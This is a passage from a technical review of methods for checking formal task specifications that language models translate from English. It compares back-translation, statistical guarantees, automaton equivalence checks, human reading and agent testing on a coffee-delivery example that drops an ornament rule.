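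The researchers measured how well a score separates wrong formulas from right ones by computing the probability that it rates a randomly chosen wrong formula as more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one. This probability is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. They compared back-translation with repeated sampling, in which the model translates the request five times and the score depends on the largest group of equivalent answers.

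| Logic | Repeated sampling | Back-translation | Average of both scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| LTL | 0.61 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| Signal temporal logic | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| SpaTiaL, a logic for spatial relations | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.92 |

The repeated-sampling score detects requests that the model translates inconsistently, and the back-translation score can detect errors that the model makes every time. Agreement among the five samples was weak evidence that a formula was correct. In signal temporal logic, 37.5 per cent of the formulas on which the samples agreed were wrong.

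Back-translation should catch the faulty coffee formula, because the description would mention coffee and the office but no ornaments. In the LTL experiment, back-translation scored 0.80 on formulas with at least four propositions, where more of the errors concerned content, but only 0.56 on formulas with at most two. Nearly all errors in the short formulas were wrong operators or misplaced brackets, and formulas with these errors still read plausibly when translated into English. The check can't help if the designer forgot to mention the ornaments in the request, since the description would then match the request.

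A judge model is also an imperfect substitute for a person. When Abdelrahman Ibrahim and colleagues gave three models an expert's solution and a marking sheet, the models' agreement with human graders ranged from 0.59 to 0.69, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The models mostly erred by withholding credit, so as reviewers they might raise false alarms more often than they miss faults.

### What a statistical guarantee covers

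Some systems are designed to keep translation errors within a limit. *ConformalNL2LTL*, by Sundarsingh, Wang and colleagues (2025), builds a formula one symbol at a time. At each step, it queries GPT-4o ten times and uses the share of answers that give each candidate symbol as its confidence in that symbol. It keeps every candidate whose share reaches a threshold. If several remain, it asks DeepSeek-V3 the same question and keeps only the candidates that both models support. If more than one is still left, a person chooses.

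The system sets the threshold using calibration instructions whose correct formulas are known. For each one, it records the lowest share that either model gave to any symbol of the correct formula. With 200 instructions and a target of 95 per cent, it sets the threshold low enough that at least 191 of the 200 correct formulas keep all their symbols.

The theorem states that, for a new instruction from the same distribution as the calibration examples,

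P(the final formula is equivalent to the instruction) ≥ 1 − α,

where α is the error rate the designer is willing to accept. The settings must stay the same, and the person must always choose the correct symbol when the system offers it. If the system doesn't offer it, the person stops the translation, which counts as a failure.

In tests, targets of 95, 97 and 99 per cent produced success rates of 94.4, 96.8 and 99.2 per cent respectively. Even at the highest target, the system consulted a person on 4 per cent of formulas, compared with 36.5 per cent without the second model. Each result comes from ten rounds of 20 test instructions, drawn from 1,000 robot tasks that the researchers generated.

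The guarantee applies to the average over instructions and doesn't certify any particular formula. If one instruction in twenty contains a prohibition such as "without stepping on an ornament", a system could drop every prohibition, get everything else right and still meet a 95 per cent target. In the coffee task, the model must continue with "and" after F(coffee ∧ F office) instead of ending the formula. If its ten answers include both "and" and "end", the system may ask for help, but if all ten are "end", it finishes the faulty formula without asking.

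The guarantee also depends on whose interpretation the calibration formulas reflect. Sundarsingh and colleagues discuss an instruction to avoid region 5 until reaching street 4 "while delivering" an item. The delivery may be a separate task, or it may have to follow the arrival at street 4. They chose the first reading. A user who means the second would receive a wrong formula that counts as correct under the guarantee.

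Wang and colleagues offer a different guarantee. Their system accepts or withholds each finished formula, and the guarantee limits the share of all instructions for which it accepts a wrong one. Withheld formulas count as harmless. With 200 calibration examples and a limit of 10 per cent, the system uses the most lenient threshold that accepts at most 19 wrong formulas among them.

The 10 per cent limit applies to wrong formulas accepted as a share of all instructions, so the share of accepted formulas that are wrong can be higher. On signal temporal logic, where about 48 per cent of the translations were wrong, the system accepted 34.7 per cent of the instructions at this limit. Up to 10/34.7, or 29 per cent, of the accepted formulas could therefore be wrong under the guarantee. By the researchers' equations, the system could have accepted about 21 per cent of the instructions at the same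 limit with an uninformative score, and about 62 per cent with a perfect one.

Both guarantees depend on new instructions resembling the calibration set. When Wang and colleagues calibrated their system on instructions of medium difficulty and used it on the hardest ones, it accepted wrong formulas for 12.3 per cent of instructions, above the 10 per cent limit. A filter that rejects unusual instructions reduced this to 7.6 per cent. But after calibration on the hardest instructions, the error rate on the medium ones was 15.1 per cent with or without the filter, because the filter didn't flag them as unusual.

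### Running two automata in parallel

If the designer has a trusted automaton to compare against, a program can find any difference between it and the candidate. The program starts from the pair of initial states and explores every pair the two automata can reach by reading the same labels, first in one step, then in two, and so on. If it reaches a pair in which one automaton accepts and the other doesn't, the labels that led there form a counterexample. No counterexample is shorter, because the program explores short traces first.

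For the coffee task, the intended automaton has four states and the faulty one has three. Assume that each square has at most one label and that the episode ends after a successful delivery. One of the shortest traces on which they differ is:

| Event | Intended automaton | Faulty automaton |
|---|---|---|
| Start | no coffee | no coffee |
| Ornament | failure | no coffee |
| Coffee | failure | has coffee |
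| Office | failure | success |

The program needs to visit only six of the 4 · 3 = 12 possible pairs of states. If it explores every reachable pair without finding a disagreement, the automata are trace equivalent.

Two inequivalent DFAs with n and m states always differ on some trace of length at most

n + m − 2.

To see why, we can sort all n + m states into two groups, accepting and non-accepting. In each round, we then split any group whose members lead to different groups on the same event. Each round takes into account traces one event longer than the round before. If a round creates no new group, no later round can either. There can't be more than n + m groups, so the splitting ends after at most n + m − 2 rounds. If the two initial states are still in the same group, no trace can tell the automata apart.

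The bound for the coffee automata is 5 steps, and they differ after 3. Comparing all traces up to length 15, the limit in the RM-VLM test, would show whether any two automata with up to 17 states in total are equivalent. Two 10-state automata could need traces of length 18.

The same method works for reward machines if the program compares the rewards on each pair of transitions, which raises the bound by one. This comparison detects misplaced rewards, such as one given for getting the coffee instead of delivering it. It also reports harmless differences, such as those caused by potential-based shaping.

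The program must be given the combinations of events that can occur together. Without the assumption of one label per square, the shortest trace on which the coffee automata differ is a single step with coffee, office and ornament all true, which no agent can produce. The designer can exclude such traces by tracking the map as a third automaton. But the search then covers only traces that are possible on that map, so a map without ornaments would hide the error again.

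### Showing a person the difference

Most designers have no trusted automaton to compare a translation with, because they asked for the translation to avoid writing one. They can compare two translations instead. If the second translation kept the ornament rule, the program finds the trace in the table above and can present it as a question that the designer can answer without reading any logic: "The robot steps on an ornament, fetches coffee and takes it to the office. Should it earn the reward?"

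LLMon, a 2025 tool by Cohen and colleagues, uses distinguishing traces in this way to resolve ambiguous requirements. According to Andresel and colleagues, it relies on language models for every step of the translation. A trace found by searching through pairs of states, by contrast, is certain to separate the two candidates.

A sentence from Andresel and colleagues' experiments would suit this method: "Whenever a and b do not hold, c holds eventually." It can mean that c must eventually hold whenever both a and b are false, or whenever at least one of them is. LTLGuard's reading depended on which similar example it retrieved, and changing the stored formula changed the output. The two readings differ on a one-step trace in which only a is true, so asking the engineer whether that trace is acceptable would reveal which reading they intend.

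The program can keep a wrong formula even when the designer answers correctly. Suppose one translation keeps the order of events but omits the ornament rule, and the other keeps the ornament rule but loses the order, F coffee ∧ F office ∧ G ¬ornament. The shortest trace on which they disagree is "office, coffee", which only the second accepts. The designer rightly refuses the reward, so the program keeps the first formula. To avoid this, the program should also show a trace that only the first accepts, such as "ornament, coffee, office". The designer would reject that too, which shows that neither translation is right. If both translations omit the ornament rule, the program will not ask about ornaments.

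An agent can test a machine learned from rewarded traces by acting in the environment, without asking a person. In the JIRP example, where several machines fitted the recorded coffee traces, the agent could walk into the office twice without coffee to see whether it earns a reward. This is faster than waiting for the trace to occur by chance.

### How well people read specifications

Researchers often recommend formulas and automata on the grounds that people can inspect them. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, tested this claim with 62 participants, some of whom already knew formal methods. The participants saw sets of constraints in signal temporal logic for an agent playing capture the flag on a grid. They judged whether the constraints would keep the agent safe and let it complete its task.

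Participants' judgements were right 45 per cent of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Random guessing on a yes-or-no question would give 50 per cent. Participants tended to approve specifications, which made them more accurate on valid ones than on invalid ones. Familiarity with formal methods and level of education had significant effects on accuracy.

A tendency to approve is the wrong bias for somebody looking for loopholes. Suppose, using invented figures, that reviewers approve 60 per cent of valid specifications and 70 per cent of faulty ones, which also gives an average accuracy of 45 per cent. If 20 per cent of the specifications are faulty before review, nearly 23 per cent of the approved ones will be faulty, and the review will probably have made the designer more confident in them.

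People often misread LTL, and *Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman et al., 2022) is devoted to misconceptions about it. Experts also make mistakes. The nl2spec prompt included a worked example with missing brackets, and the ARM-FM appendix included a machine that used more states than it declared.

People may still be able to check a small automaton despite the capture-the-flag result, because predicting how an agent will play a game under several constraints is harder than following a coffee machine with three states. The engineers in the aerospace study quickly corrected Req2LTL's remaining errors on a diagram, although correcting an error is easier than noticing one. To find the fault in the coffee formula, a reader has to notice that something is missing, and someone inclined to approve the formula may miss it. Siu and colleagues conclude that their data don't support the belief that formal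 specifications are inherently interpretable to a useful degree. They recommend better presentation and training, and want researchers to test both before claiming interpretability.

### Training an agent and watching it

A designer can also train an agent on the candidate machine in simulation and watch its behaviour. This tests the structure, the reward values and the labelling function together, and someone who can't read LTL can still spot a bad result, such as a broken ornament.

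An agent trained on the faulty coffee formula reveals the error only if breaking an ornament shortens its route. Suppose an ornament blocks the shortest route on one map in ten. If the agent learns the best route on each map, testing it on ten random maps will expose the error 65 per cent of the time, and on 20 maps 88 per cent. A designer who deliberately places ornaments in the way could find the error on the first map, but would have to think of testing ornaments.

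The agent may also miss a loophole in a short test and find it in a longer run. On a map as small as OfficeWorld, a program can avoid this problem by computing the best policy exactly.

The test also needs a measure of success that doesn't come from the candidate machine. The faulty machine gives full reward for a delivery even if an ornament is broken on the way, so a chart of its rewards would look excellent. The designer has to watch the recordings or count broken ornaments separately. Even then, success varies with the task, as Chen and colleagues found when they deliberately damaged their Minecraft automata.

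### The checks compared

| Check | Catches | Misses | Needs | Coffee formula without the ornament rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar | Malformed formulas | All well-formed errors | A parser | Missed |
| Satisfiability | Contradictions and impossible tasks | All errors that only make a formula more permissive | A solver and facts about the environment | Missed |
| Vacuity | Conditions with no effect; rules an agent obeys by avoiding them | Missing rules | An equivalence test or an agent's traces | Missed |
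| Unused propositions | Some dropped conditions | Wrong operators, order or rewards | A fixed list of propositions | Caught, along with false alarms |
| Back-translation | Dropped or added content | Many errors in operators and brackets; omissions in the request | A model to describe the formula and a judge | Probably caught |
| Statistical guarantee | Limits the average error rate | Errors the models make consistently | Correct formulas for similar instructions | Caught only if the models' answers raise doubt |
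| Equivalence with a reference | Every difference in accepted traces or, if compared, rewards | Errors in the reference; false labels | A trusted automaton | Caught |
| Equivalence with a rival translation | Differences between the two | Errors they share | A second translation and somebody to judge traces | Caught if the rival kept the rule |
| Reading by a person | Some errors of any kind | Many faulty specifications, because readers tend to approve | A reader who knows the notation | Uncertain |
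| Training an agent | Loopholes that pay on the test maps, including those from wrong rewards or labels | Errors the test maps don't expose | A simulator and a separate measure of success | Caught if breaking an ornament shortens the route |
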